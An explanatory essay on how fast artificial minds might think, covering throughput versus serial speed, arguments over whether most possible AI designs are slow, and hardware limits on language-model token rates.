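# How fast possible artificial minds would run, and whether fast ones are likely to be built

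## What it means for a mind to be fast

An artificial mind is a computer program, or a machine running one, that can reason and solve problems over some range of tasks. People can move such a program to faster hardware or run many copies of it at once, which they can't do with a human brain. For decades, writers on AI have asked what would happen if artificial minds thought much faster than people do, and especially whether fast minds would soon build better ones, so that AI capability rose over months or days instead of decades. The extreme case, in which AI systems improve AI systems in ever shorter cycles, is usually called an *intelligence explosion*.

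Rapid capability gain is unlikely, according to one long-running argument, because most possible AI designs are slow or never speed up their own improvement. Alexander Kruel made a version of this argument in 2011 in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*. He argued that most AI designs with the potential for superhuman intelligence, if they had simple goals, would "just bob up and down as slowly as possible". He thought that harmless outcomes might be far more numerous than those in which an AI works perfectly and wreaks havoc. The standard reply is that nobody picks designs at random from the possible ones.

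"Slow" can describe an AI's lack of drive to expand or the speed of its thinking. Kruel's example is an AI tasked with computing as many digits of pi as it can, and he finds it far-fetched that such a system would care about taking over the universe to get its digits sooner. His claim concerns the AI's motivation and has little to do with how quickly it thinks. A program could think a million times faster than a brain and still fit his description, provided it spent all that thinking on digits and none on growing.

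### A thousand copies and one fast copy

Suppose a company owns a program that thinks as well as a competent engineer, and can run either a thousand copies at human speed or one copy at a thousand times human speed. Either arrangement would take an hour to solve a thousand separate problems that would each take a person an hour. The thousand copies would solve one problem each, while the fast copy would solve them in turn, taking 3.6 seconds on each.

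If the problem is instead a chain of a thousand one-hour steps, each of which needs the answer to the one before, the fast copy again takes an hour. The thousand copies take a thousand hours, about six weeks of work day and night, because only one of them can work at a time.

The two arrangements have the same *throughput*, which is the total amount of thinking done per unit of time across all copies and parallel streams. They differ in *serial speed*, which is how quickly one line of thought advances when each step must wait for the one before. *Operating speed* is closer to the everyday notion, which is how quickly a mind does a given piece of thinking compared with a person doing the same piece to the same standard. Serial speed affects operating speed but does not determine it. A program that takes a hundred small steps where a person takes one, but takes each step a hundred times faster,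 only keeps pace with the person. On a task that divides well into independent parts, a mind with many parallel streams can finish early even if no single stream is fast.

Katja Grace compares a fast mind with a group in *Superintelligence 5*, her 2014 notes for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In her example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one would. A group has to divide the task, it loses effort to communication, and none of its members is as fast as the fast mind. Grace infers that a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can do, at least as well. She considers one counterexample, that groups bring together different knowledge and approaches, but mostly discounts it because a single fast mind could use different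 approaches at different times. Perhaps it could, but a sped-up copy of one engineer may not have as many different ideas to try as ten people would.

An organisation can have high throughput but low serial speed. Bostrom remarked in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) that the scientific community can do things no individual can, but that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. Grace's example is the American retailer Target. An employee can move to stop a shoplifter as quickly as anybody else, but any thinking the company as a whole contributed, in the form of procedures and incentives, happened beforehand, perhaps over months or years.

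The literature does not always separate the two quantities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, lists "internal processing speed" among the advantages of digital minds. It explains that more computing power can raise this speed either by making sequential computation faster or by adding parallel computation. Of the two, only faster sequential computation helps with the thousand-step problem.

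### Fast at what?

Speed is always speed at a particular task. A pocket calculator adds two ten-digit numbers before a person has finished reading them, but it has no speed at writing essays because it never produces one. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the word "savant" for systems that greatly exceed people in only one or a few domains, and includes both calculators and programs that predict how proteins fold.

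Operating speed also depends on the standard the work must meet. A program that writes an article fifty times faster than a journalist has an operating speed of fifty only if an editor would accept both articles. Most real systems therefore have high operating speeds on some tasks and undefined speeds on others, where their work doesn't meet the standard.

The exception is the *whole brain emulation*, a computer model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think as that person would. A single number describes its speed, because running the model ten times faster makes every mental task ten times faster without changing how well it is done. This is why so many thought experiments use emulations. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson calls them "ems", and has a kilo-em run at a thousand times human speed and a milli-em at a thousandth.

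An emulation's owner chooses how fast it runs and pays for that speed. *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, explains Hanson's reasoning about the price. An emulation that runs twice as fast as another needs about twice as much computing power, but around the same amount of memory to store the contents of its brain. Halving an emulation's speed therefore nearly halves its cost, until it is so slow that memory makes up most of the cost. Other digital minds share at least part of this flexibility, since, as Genewein and colleagues point out, operators can speed up, slow down or halt a digital computer. This is a problem for the claim that most designs are slow, because in many cases the design alone determines very little about a mind's speed until somebody chooses the hardware.

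Bostrom defines a *speed superintelligence* as a system that "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", as *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes from his book. This definition specifies both the tasks, which are everything a human intellect can do, and the standard of comparison, which is human speed. A calculator doesn't qualify because it can do only a few of those tasks. Bostrom contrasts a speed superintelligence with a *collective superintelligence*, a large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance, mostly a matter of throughput, far exceeds that of any current system, and with a *quality superintelligence*, which is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

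*On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces Bostrom's examples of what fast minds could do. In these examples, an emulation running at ten thousand times the speed of a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom also imagines a mind at the lower speed watching a friend drop a teacup, which seems to fall for several hours. That figure is somewhat too long, because a cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall a metre, or an hour and a quarter of subjective time. The thesis example holds only for work that needs nothing but thought and typing, since a doctorate in cell biology would also require experiments that a faster mind could not speed up by thinking faster.

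### How fast people are

For language, the human baseline is two or three words a second. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put an advanced typist at 120 words a minute and a comfortable rate of narration at 160. The two Caltech biologists then convert such figures into bits, one bit being the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives for the typist

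2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

and for the narrator about 13. Force the typist to copy random letters, and the speed drops sharply.

People process information at rates of the same order of magnitude in tasks that depend little on finger movements. In blindfold speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Since the cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ arrangements, this is 65 bits in 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second. Zheng and Meister collect many more measurements, some of which appear below.

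| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

These rates span about a tenfold range, so the headline figure of 10 bits per second is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. It also depends on what counts as output. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, counts pressing a different key while typing as information because it changes the text, but does not count pressing the same key harder or blinking between keystrokes. Zheng and Meister see no clear way to define a rate for dancing or dreaming, and they leave both out.

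The rate in words or bits per second has a more serious limit as a measure of thought, because it counts only output. A chess player who spends ten minutes choosing among thirty legal moves delivers about five bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per second, and may have been thinking very hard. The rate is a fair baseline for fluent work like transcription and conversation, but finishing time is a better guide for hard problems. These limits matter little for Bostrom's examples, where an emulation at ten thousand times human speed would talk at some 27,000 words a second. They matter a good deal for a claim that a system is three times as fast as a person, because human rates differ by more than that from one task to another.

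### Fast minds and accelerating minds

Picture an emulated translator who runs at ten thousand times human speed and spends every moment on commercial contracts. Businesses get their contracts sooner, and AI research goes on at whatever pace it had before. The translator is very fast and is also a *non-accelerating mind*, one whose work does not make the next improvement in AI come sooner. (The boundary is a matter of degree. Even contracts might help a chip factory open a week early.)

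A slow mind can still accelerate AI development. A system that reasons at half the pace of a human researcher might spend a year studying how to train AI models and find a method that brings the next system forward by three years. The system doesn't have to want this, because *self-improvement*, the use of an AI system to make itself or its successor more capable, can happen entirely on its developers' initiative. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that a mundane form has already begun, in which models create or select better training data for later models.

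A mind can make the next improvement come sooner without starting an intelligence explosion of the kind Bostrom describes. In his contribution to Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), a "seed AI" makes a smarter version of itself, which then does the same, each cycle faster than the last, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or even hours. Whether the gains shrink or compound from cycle to cycle is a question about growth equations, and it can't be settled by knowing how fast a single mind runs.

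An AI also does not have to accelerate anything to be dangerous. A commenter on Kruel's post *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* argued that a system with a good model of the world and some goals could do great harm without self-improvement, by harnessing the huge stock of existing processors, which work millions of times faster than brains. Showing that nearly all minds are non-accelerating would therefore weaken the case for an explosion but would not reduce this other danger.

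### Possible, buildable, used

The phrase "most AI designs" can refer to three populations. *Possible designs* are all the minds that could exist in principle. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a program, and therefore as a number, and concludes that there are infinitely many. His collection includes versions of the same mind that differ only in how long they pause after each step of computation. *Buildable designs* are those that engineers could make with present knowledge, money and machines. *Used designs* are those that somebody has built and keeps running.

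An emulation of a human brain is presumably a possible design, but nobody can build one yet. A chatbot that waits an hour between words is easy to build, but hardly anyone has a reason to run it. An ordinary commercial chatbot belongs to all three populations. Yampolskiy observes that minds designed by human engineers occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible minds, so they could be almost all fast or almost all slow, regardless of how fast other possible minds are.

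People who reason from one population to another often overlook the process that connects the two. *counting arguments and ai* traces this habit to a creationist argument that a working protein is practically impossible to find because almost none of the possible amino acid sequences do anything. That argument overlooks the fact that evolution does not look for proteins by drawing whole sequences at random. The same mistake can also make AI look more alarming. Two designs can be close together in the space of possible intelligence and still take engineers decades to get from one to the other. For this reason, AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine* rejects the argument that the dullest and sharpest human brains are almost identical in design, so the human range must be very narrow and AI development will cross it very quickly.

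## Whether most possible designs are slow

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, on the website Read the Sequences, that the space of possible minds is so large that almost any statement about all of them is false. He considers only minds that can be specified in a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes) or less. There are roughly 2 to the power of a trillion bit strings of that size, a number with some 300 billion digits. Any claim that all minds do something therefore has about that many possible counterexamples, and any claim that at least one mind does it has as many possible examples.

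The word "chances" is a little loose, because the strings are not independent draws and most of them don't encode minds. A few universal claims are also true as a matter of logic. For instance, no program of any length can work out, for every program, whether it will ever halt. But logic doesn't rule out fast minds or slow ones, so some possible mind is almost certainly fast, which would make the claim that all possible minds are slow false.

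The argument leaves open what proportion of minds are fast, because both verdicts would be the same whether exactly one mind in the whole space were fast or exactly one were slow. Yudkowsky concludes only that people should resist claims about all minds or about none. He illustrates this with a map on which all of humanity is a tiny dot. Areas on the map shouldn't be read as shares of possible minds, because nobody has decided what a square centimetre stands for.

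"Most designs" has no meaning without a *measure*, the mathematical term for a rule that gives each set of designs a weight. This applies equally to claims about speed and to Kruel's claim that most AI designs would not race ahead.

### Minds as programs

Counting minds requires a list of them. Since Yampolskiy treats minds as numbered programs, one can go through the whole numbers in order, test whether each encodes a mind, and keep those that do. But as Yampolskiy acknowledges, Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary program is a mind. He suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on the test. If the test consists of running the program and waiting for signs of intelligence, a mind that needs a century to answer its first question will fail a test that lasts a day, so the time limit determines how many slow minds are on the list.

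A complete list would also be infinite, so the percentage of fast minds on it would depend on the order in which they were listed. Yampolskiy's two proofs that there are infinitely many minds illustrate this. One uses the family of delayed minds described earlier. For any given speed, only finitely many members of this family are faster, which suggests that almost all minds are slow. The other starts with a mind that has a favourite number N and copies it with N + 1 in its place, then N + 2, and so on forever. If the first mind is fast, this produces infinitely many minds that are equally fast. About half the minds are fast in a list that alternates between the two families, but about 90% are fast in a list of exactly the same minds that takes nine favourite-number minds for every delayed one.

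A similar difficulty affects a stronger claim, that "the majority of possible minds is more intelligent than human minds". Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, infer this from two premises: the space of possible minds is the set of possible cognitive algorithms, and human minds can perform only a limited number of them. (The article *High Performance Computing of Possible Minds* repeats the inference word for word.)

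The premises imply that most possible minds run algorithms that no human mind can run. To conclude that most possible minds are more intelligent than ours, we would also need to assume that algorithms humans can't run are better than those they can, which is false in general. For example, a program about as intelligent as a mouse could be given any number as its favourite, and each number would make a different mind. Almost all of these minds would have favourite numbers too long for any person to hold in memory, so they would do something no human mind can do while still being only about as intelligent as a mouse.

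By the same style of reasoning, Yampolskiy's own account of intelligence tests would support the opposite conclusion, that most possible minds are less intelligent than people. He describes such tests as counting how many problems a subject can solve in a given time, and each clever mind has infinitely many delayed versions that would run out of time before solving any.

Capping the length of the programs makes the count finite, but the inference still fails. About half of all strings of up to a trillion bits are exactly a trillion bits long, so most designs are long. That doesn't mean most are clever, because a trillion-bit string can also be a short, dull program followed by junk.

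### Theorems about running time

Computer scientists have proved several results that seem to settle how fast most programs are. The oldest is Claude Shannon's 1949 result on Boolean functions, which take a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. A circuit computes such a function with gates, each of which combines two signals into one. Shannon used a simple counting argument to show that most Boolean functions need enormous circuits.

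A function of 40 yes-or-no inputs assigns a yes or a no to each of their 2⁴⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, so there are 2 to the power of 1.1 trillion such functions. Describing one gate of a circuit takes about 70 bits, 4 for its type and 33 for each of the two signals it receives, so a circuit of up to ten billion gates can be described in some 700 billion bits. Circuits of this size can therefore compute at most 2 to the power of 700 billion functions, a vanishingly small fraction of the total. The typical function of *n* inputs needs on the order of 2ⁿ/*n* gates.

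A computation that needs many gates is not necessarily slow, because the number of gates measures total work, which affects throughput more than serial speed. Any function of 40 inputs, for example, has a circuit fewer than fifty layers deep, which checks all 1.1 trillion input combinations in parallel and then merges the results. If someone could build this circuit, and signals crossed it without delay, it would produce the answer after fewer than fifty gate operations in sequence.

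The functions that make the theorem true are also nothing like minds. A typical one is a patternless table with no description much shorter than the table. Programs of up to a trillion bits can compute fewer than one in 2 to the power of 99 billion of the functions of 40 inputs, because there are far fewer such programs than functions. Nearly all the functions that Shannon's theorem describes are therefore outside Yudkowsky's trillion-bit space.

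Some useful problems are also hard, but the essayist Gwern explains in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that hardness theorems rarely determine how long real work takes. They typically concern the worst case, exact solutions, and how running time grows with the size of the problem, and they leave out constant factors that can be several orders of magnitude. One of his examples is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. It is intractable in the worst case, yet people have solved instances with up to 85,900 cities and found a tour of 1,904,711 cities within 0.0474% of the optimum. Gwern also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that limits on digital computation might plausibly apply to brains too. If a problem is equally hard for both, a machine will be slow at it, but no slower than a person.

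*Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, by Calude and Stay, begins with a toy computer that has eight possible three-bit programs. Two stop at the first step, four stop between step 8 and step 16, and two run forever. Calude and Stay then prove that, for programs of any length *N*, if a program is still running after a certain time, the share of later times at which it could halt shrinks towards zero.

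"Quickly" in this theorem means within a number of steps that is around 2 to the power of *N* plus a constant. For a program of 100 bits, ignoring the constant, this is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. Calude and Stay call such computations hopeless for most interesting mathematical conjectures, whose programs are longer than 100 bits. A program that searches for a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis has 7,780 bits, and for a program of a trillion bits the bound is useless.

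Short programs can stop far sooner than the theorem's bound, which for 84 bits would be at least 10²⁵ steps. In *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness*, Cristian Calude and his colleagues ran every program of up to 84 bits on one particular machine for 100 instructions each, and proved that any program still running at that point would run forever.

Halting is a poor measure of speed of thought. A program that stops at its first step has usually done nothing, while an excellent assistant might answer every question within a second and never halt, because it always waits for the next one. The result also depends on assumptions for which there is no natural choice. Calude and Stay point out that no uniform distribution over all whole numbers exists, so they have to postulate a probability distribution over running times. They also show that someone could rig the underlying computer so that short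 programs take extremely long or long ones finish almost at once. They can only recommend using a computer that is "honest" in counting its steps.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) goes further and builds a preference for speed into the measure itself. It proposes the *speed prior*, which assigns probabilities to strings of data before anyone has seen them. The prior is based on the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes longer than a time *t* to compute should be inversely proportional to *t*, so doubling *t* halves that total. One way to sample from the prior is to toss a coin until it comes up heads, and to set a budget of 2ⁱ computing steps if that took *i* tosses. A computer then runs a program whose bits are also chosen by coin toss, and each new bit it reads halves the budget.

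With this measure, Schmidhuber can prove something close to "most programs are fast". If a fast program exists for an endless string of data, then the share of the probability that comes from much slower programs for the same string falls to zero as the data grow longer, however many slow programs there are. But slow programs get less probability because of the postulate, which Schmidhuber defends by arguing that processes needing unlimited resources should have no probability. Someone who weights programs by length alone can accept his proof and still disagree about which programs are typical.

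Later work on the speed prior also concerns prediction. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) design a variant and prove that it can predict sequences from any source whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Calculating their prior can take doubly exponential time, so a measure that favours fast computation may itself be extremely slow to compute. The prior assigns weights to strings of data, and neither Schmidhuber nor Filan and colleagues ask which of the programs that produce those strings would count as minds.

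### A census of small machines

For very small programs, researchers can count instead of proving theorems. In *Program-size versus Time complexity*, Joosten, Soler-Toscano and Zenil (2011) did this with Turing machines, idealised computers in which a head moves along a tape of cells, reading and rewriting them according to a fixed table of rules. They ran all 4,096 machines with two internal states and two symbols, and all 2,985,984 with three states and two symbols, for up to 1,000 steps on each of 21 inputs. Where a machine's running times followed a regular pattern past that limit, they filled in the missing values.

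Joosten and colleagues took 74 functions that two-state machines can compute and compared how three-state machines compute them. Of 3,414 three-state methods, only 122 were faster than the two-state ones. The average three-state method took about 2,380 times as long, and the worst took more than a million times as long. They conclude that someone who picks a program at random from those that do a given job has almost no chance of getting a faster one by allowing larger programs.

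This is probably the best available evidence for the view that most programs are slower than they need to be, but there are good reasons to be cautious about it. Most of the two-state machines already did their job in the simplest possible way, with a single pass over the tape, so there was little room for improvement. Also, a method that isn't faster may be equally fast rather than slower. In a similar census, Stephen Wolfram's *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* examined a function that only one two-state machine computes, in time that grows with the square of the input's length. Wolfram found 352 three-state machines that compute the same function. Ten of them were slightly faster in the worst case, and the other 342 tied with the original.

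The average of 2,380 is also misleading, because a few very slow machines raise it far above the running time of a typical machine. Joosten and colleagues found that among the three-state machines whose running time depends on the input, 93% have a running time that grows in proportion to the input's length, and only 1.4% have one that grows exponentially.

Wolfram found the same spread even among machines that just return their input unchanged. In his census, 299 two-state machines do this. Some take constant time, some take time proportional to the input's length, and a few take exponential time because they run through every number they can write before returning the original. He attributes the typical slowness of larger machines to "puttering around". He notes that a big enough machine can hold a lookup table with answers for any number of cases. A trillion-bit mind would have plenty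 of room for such a table, which a three-state machine is too small to hold, so judging large programs by the census may well make them seem slower than they are.

### A fast program with a delay added

The following example, which is the author's own, isolates the effect of the measure. It uses versions of one fast program that all reach the same answers and differ only in how much time they waste. Version *n* takes 2ⁿ steps for every step of the original, so version 1 is half as fast and version 20 is about a million times slower.

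Each version must contain the number *n*, and a standard way to write it is the Elias gamma code. This is the number in binary, preceded by one zero for each digit after the first, so the computer can tell where the number ends. The number 1 becomes "1", 2 becomes "010" and 5 becomes "00101". The code uses 2⌊log₂ *n*⌋ + 1 bits, where the brackets mean rounding down.

Each version can be weighted by its code length, with the weight halving for every extra bit. Counting all trillion-bit strings equally gives this weighting if the computer reads its program from the front of the string and ignores the rest, because a particular program of *k* bits is then at the front of one string in 2ᵏ. The versions differ only in the bits for *n*, so only those bits affect their relative weights.

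| *n* | Times slower than the original | Bits for *n* | Weight of each version | Weight of the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 4–8 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 16–128 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 256–32,768 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |
| 16–31 | 65,536–2.1 billion | 9 | 1/512 | 1/32 |
| 32 and above | 4.3 billion or more | 11 or more | 1/2,048 or less | 1/32 |

Half the weight lies on the fastest version. Delays of a million-fold or more begin at *n* = 20, and their share is

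12 × 1/512 + 1/32 ≈ 5.5%

where the 12 versions are those from 20 to 31. By this measure, most designs are fairly fast. The average delay, however, is infinite. Version 20 contributes its delay of about a million times its weight of 1/512, which is 2,048, and version 40 contributes about 537 million. The contributions eventually grow without limit, because delays double at every step while the weights shrink much more slowly. As in the census of Turing machines, a typical design is quick and the average is dreadful.

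Suppose each version's weight is also divided by its delay, in the spirit of the speed prior. The fastest version then holds 83% of the total weight. The share of million-fold delays falls from 5.5% to about one in 80 million, and the average delay falls from infinity to 3.3.

If one instead ignores code length and counts each version from 1 to 1,000 once, 98.1% of them are at least a million times slower than the original. Raising the upper limit brings this share arbitrarily close to 100%.

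Even a measure based on code length depends on the choice of language. If *n* is written as *n* ones followed by a zero, long delays take more bits, and the share of designs slowed a million-fold drops to about one in 520,000. If the language can express 2 to the power of 2ⁿ in as few bits as 2ⁿ, the share rises to about 22%. A language with a still more compact way of writing huge numbers would raise it further.

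### What survives the choice of measure

The share of slow designs depends on the measure used. In the example it ranges from one in 80 million to nearly all of them, although the family of programs stays the same and there is a case for each measure. The average delay also depends on the measure, and can be infinite or about three. It can be infinite even when the measure favours speed. Schmidhuber notes that the expected running time of his sampling procedure is unbounded, because each doubling of the time budget is half as likely and so adds the same amount to the average.

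Anyone can slow a program down without limit by adding delays, but there is a limit to speeding it up, because every task takes at least some steps. So for each fast way to do a job there are unlimited slow ways, which is presumably why the claim that most designs are slow feels obvious. The share of designs that are slow still depends on how much weight each design is given.

Another argument that holds up favours speed. If the weights assigned to all possible designs sum to one, delays longer than some point must be rare. Calude and Stay rely on this when they say that the choice of distribution hardly matters in the limit. But that point could come after a microsecond or after the lifetime of the universe, and whether most designs are slow in practice depends on where it falls.

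The delays in the example are also relative to the original program, whereas operating speed is relative to a human. If the original ran on hardware that let it think roughly a million times as fast as a human, 94.5% of the versions, weighted by code length, would be faster than a human. If the hardware only let the original match human speed, none of them would be.

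## What limits how fast a mind can run

The factor of a million in the last example comes from an old comparison between brains and chips. Neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second, while transistors in a processor switch about a billion times a second. Signals also travel at about 200 million metres a second in a wire, compared with roughly 100 metres a second in the fastest nerves. If electronic hardware could do a brain's work in the same number of steps, a mind running on it would think at least a million times faster than a person.

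In *subjective relativity time dilation and divergence*, Jacob Cannell estimates that a brain does a second's worth of thinking in about a thousand ticks of its fastest neurons. A brain-like chip that also needed a thousand ticks, and ran at a billion ticks a second, would do the same thinking in a microsecond. A mind running on that chip would live through a subjective year about every thirty seconds.

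The weak point is the assumption that the chip needs no more ticks than the brain. A brain has physical wiring for each of its hundreds of trillions of connections, and they can all work at once. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has about 560,000 multiplying circuits by one engineer's estimate. A large model has far more connections, so the chip must reuse its circuits many times, fetching numbers from memory in between.

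### From clock ticks to tokens

Ege Erdil (2024), a researcher at Epoch, which studies trends in AI, works out how this affects speed in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. His example is the A100, an older NVIDIA chip whose clock ticks 1.41 billion times a second. Reading from the nearest memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next nearest takes 200 to 350. Matrix multiplications make up most of a language model's work, and because of these and other delays, even the smallest takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. One that keeps the chip's circuits busy takes about 100 microseconds.

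A language model usually writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer has to wait for the one before. Erdil assumes 100 layers with two multiplications in a row in each:

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second

The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times in the 20 milliseconds it takes to produce a single token. The chip can work on many people's requests during that time, which raises its throughput but not the serial speed of any one request. Erdil concludes that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

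A commenter objects that the comparison is unfair to machines, since a neuron's firing interval isn't the timescale of useful thought either. This seems right. By Cannell's figures, people take at least 150 milliseconds to react and make three or four eye movements a second. A machine that takes 20 milliseconds per token is seven or eight times faster than a 150-millisecond reaction. Neither a token nor a reaction is a standard unit of thought, so the ratio is very rough, but it is much closer to Erdil's position than to a millionfold speedup.

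His figure of 50 tokens a second is out of date as a limit. It assumes that each multiplication keeps the chip busy, but an owner who cares more about speed can leave most of the circuits idle. If each multiplication took the minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second. Splitting each multiplication across several chips helps approach that minimum. Developers have also found ways to produce several tokens in each pass through the layers, and some models now exceed 1,000 tokens a second. Several leading models still run at not much more than 50, largely because of how companies share out their chips.

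### Reading the weights

A trained model is a long list of numbers called *weights* or *parameters*. According to *SiFAR* (2026), a paper on reducing delays between chips, a model can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but it must load its weights from memory again for each new token it writes. This gives a simple lower bound for a model that writes one token per pass:

time per token ≥ the larger of (bytes of weights read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (serial steps × delay per step)

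Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes that memory can deliver per second. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) uses it to calculate the maximum speed of a model with 7 billion two-byte parameters on an A100. For each token, the chip reads all 14 gigabytes of parameters at 2,039 gigabytes a second, which takes about 7 milliseconds and limits the speed to 145 tokens a second. The chip's arithmetic alone would allow something like 10,000 tokens a second, so its circuits spend most of the time waiting for data.

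A much larger example is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which means that it uses only some of its parameters for any one token. According to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*, it has 1.6 trillion parameters in total and 49 billion active ones. Suppose each active parameter takes one byte, and the chips that hold the model can together read 64 terabytes a second:

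49 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (64 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 0.77 milliseconds, or about 1,300 tokens per second

The same article gives its actual speed as 78.1 tokens a second, about a seventeenth of this bound. Much of the gap probably comes from *batching*, in which a provider processes many users' requests together so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. *From Position Risks to Block Survival* (2026) reports measurements of this effect on an 8-billion-parameter model running on a single H200 chip. The model produced 566 tokens a second when it handled one request at a time. Handling 32 at once raised total output tenfold, to 5,652 tokens a second, but slowed a typical request to 192 tokens a second.

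Batching increases the amount of data that chips must read in mixture-of-experts models, because different users' tokens use different experts. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) gives a formula for this increase. If each token uses one expert in *s*, chosen at random, a batch of *b* tokens uses on average a share of 1 − (1 − 1/*s*)ᵇ of all the experts. For *s* = 16, one token uses about 6% of them and sixteen tokens use 64%, so the chips must read roughly ten times as much expert data.

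Software also wastes bandwidth. According to *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026), an H100 serving one user reached only 27% of its peak memory bandwidth, while the L4, a slower chip, reached 81%. The H100 lost most of its advantage because the CPU that sends it instructions took too long to launch each operation. Better software could recover some of the lost bandwidth.

### Why adding chips stops helping

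If reading the weights takes too long, they can be spread over more chips, so that each reads only a share. But the chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer, and none can go on until the others have finished. The second term of the bound accounts for this delay.

*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a study from NVIDIA Research, calculates ideal speeds for a range of hardware. In one example, Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, is spread over 128 chips. At one byte per parameter and 4 terabytes a second per chip, reading the weights takes 0.14 milliseconds per token. The chips also synchronise three times per layer, at 1.5 microseconds each, which adds 80 × 3 × 1.5 = 360 microseconds, or 0.36 milliseconds. The total is 0.5 milliseconds, or about 2,000 tokens a second. Because synchronisation takes most of that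 time, memory of unlimited speed would raise the rate only to about 2,800 tokens a second.

Erdil assumes, more pessimistically, that each exchange takes longer as the number of chips grows, roughly in proportion to its square root. Beyond a certain number, adding chips therefore slows the model down, regardless of budget. Llama 3 70B, with two bytes per parameter, runs fastest on 26 H100s. Reading the weights then takes 1.6 milliseconds and communication takes 2.6, which gives 234 tokens a second. With four times as many chips, his equation gives 0.4 milliseconds for reading and 5.9 for communication, so the model slows to about 160 tokens a second.

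The two studies' figures differ almost ninefold for models of the same size. Part of the difference comes from the number of bytes per parameter, but most comes from the assumed speed of communication between chips. Erdil bases his delays on NVIDIA's standard communication software. Davies and colleagues use delays that have been demonstrated only on certain fast, specialised hardware, and they leave out software overheads, so their figures are better read as what good engineering might eventually reach.

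Davies and colleagues find that the two largest models they study, with 405 billion and 671 billion parameters, have maximum speeds of about 660 to 780 tokens a second with 2025 memory technology. They expect near-future hardware to sustain 1,500 to 2,800. They think that exceeding 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts to keep in memory, or methods that generate more of the text in parallel.

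### Why larger models tend to be slower

A larger model has more weights to read and usually more layers to go through in sequence. In Erdil's equation, with the best number of chips, the time per token grows approximately as

(number of layers)^(2/3) × (number of parameters)^(1/3)

Developers have tended to increase the number of layers in proportion to the fourth root of the number of parameters. By the formula, the time per token then grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a hundred times larger takes about ten times as long per token.

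This rule fits Google's PaLM models surprisingly well. The best times per token for the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds. Based on the smallest model's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. It is less reliable for mixture-of-experts models, because their total size is a poor guide to how much they read for each token. Erdil's more detailed calculations give a maximum of 215 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters in total, but only 122 for Llama 3.1 405B, which is smaller but uses all its parameters for every token.

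If more capable minds need more layers and more active parameters, they will tend to be slower on the same hardware. In the discussion of his 2024 post, Erdil calls this a trade-off between quality and serial speed, and notes that GPT-4 took longer per token than the less capable GPT-3.5. Hardware improvements offset this only slowly. He calculates maximum speeds for Llama 3 70B of 105, 132 and 152 tokens a second on three successive generations of NVIDIA chips. The trade-off holds among models made with similar methods, but a better model can still be as fast or faster, because developers can also make a model smaller without making it worse.

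### Several tokens in one pass

The bound above assumes one pass through the model for each token. One way around this is *speculative decoding*, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. The rejection rule gives the final text exactly the same probabilities as if the large model had written it alone. In Erdil's formula, predicting eight tokens ahead with an 80% chance of accepting each one gives (1 − 0.8⁸)/(1 − 0.8), or about 4.2 tokens per pass.

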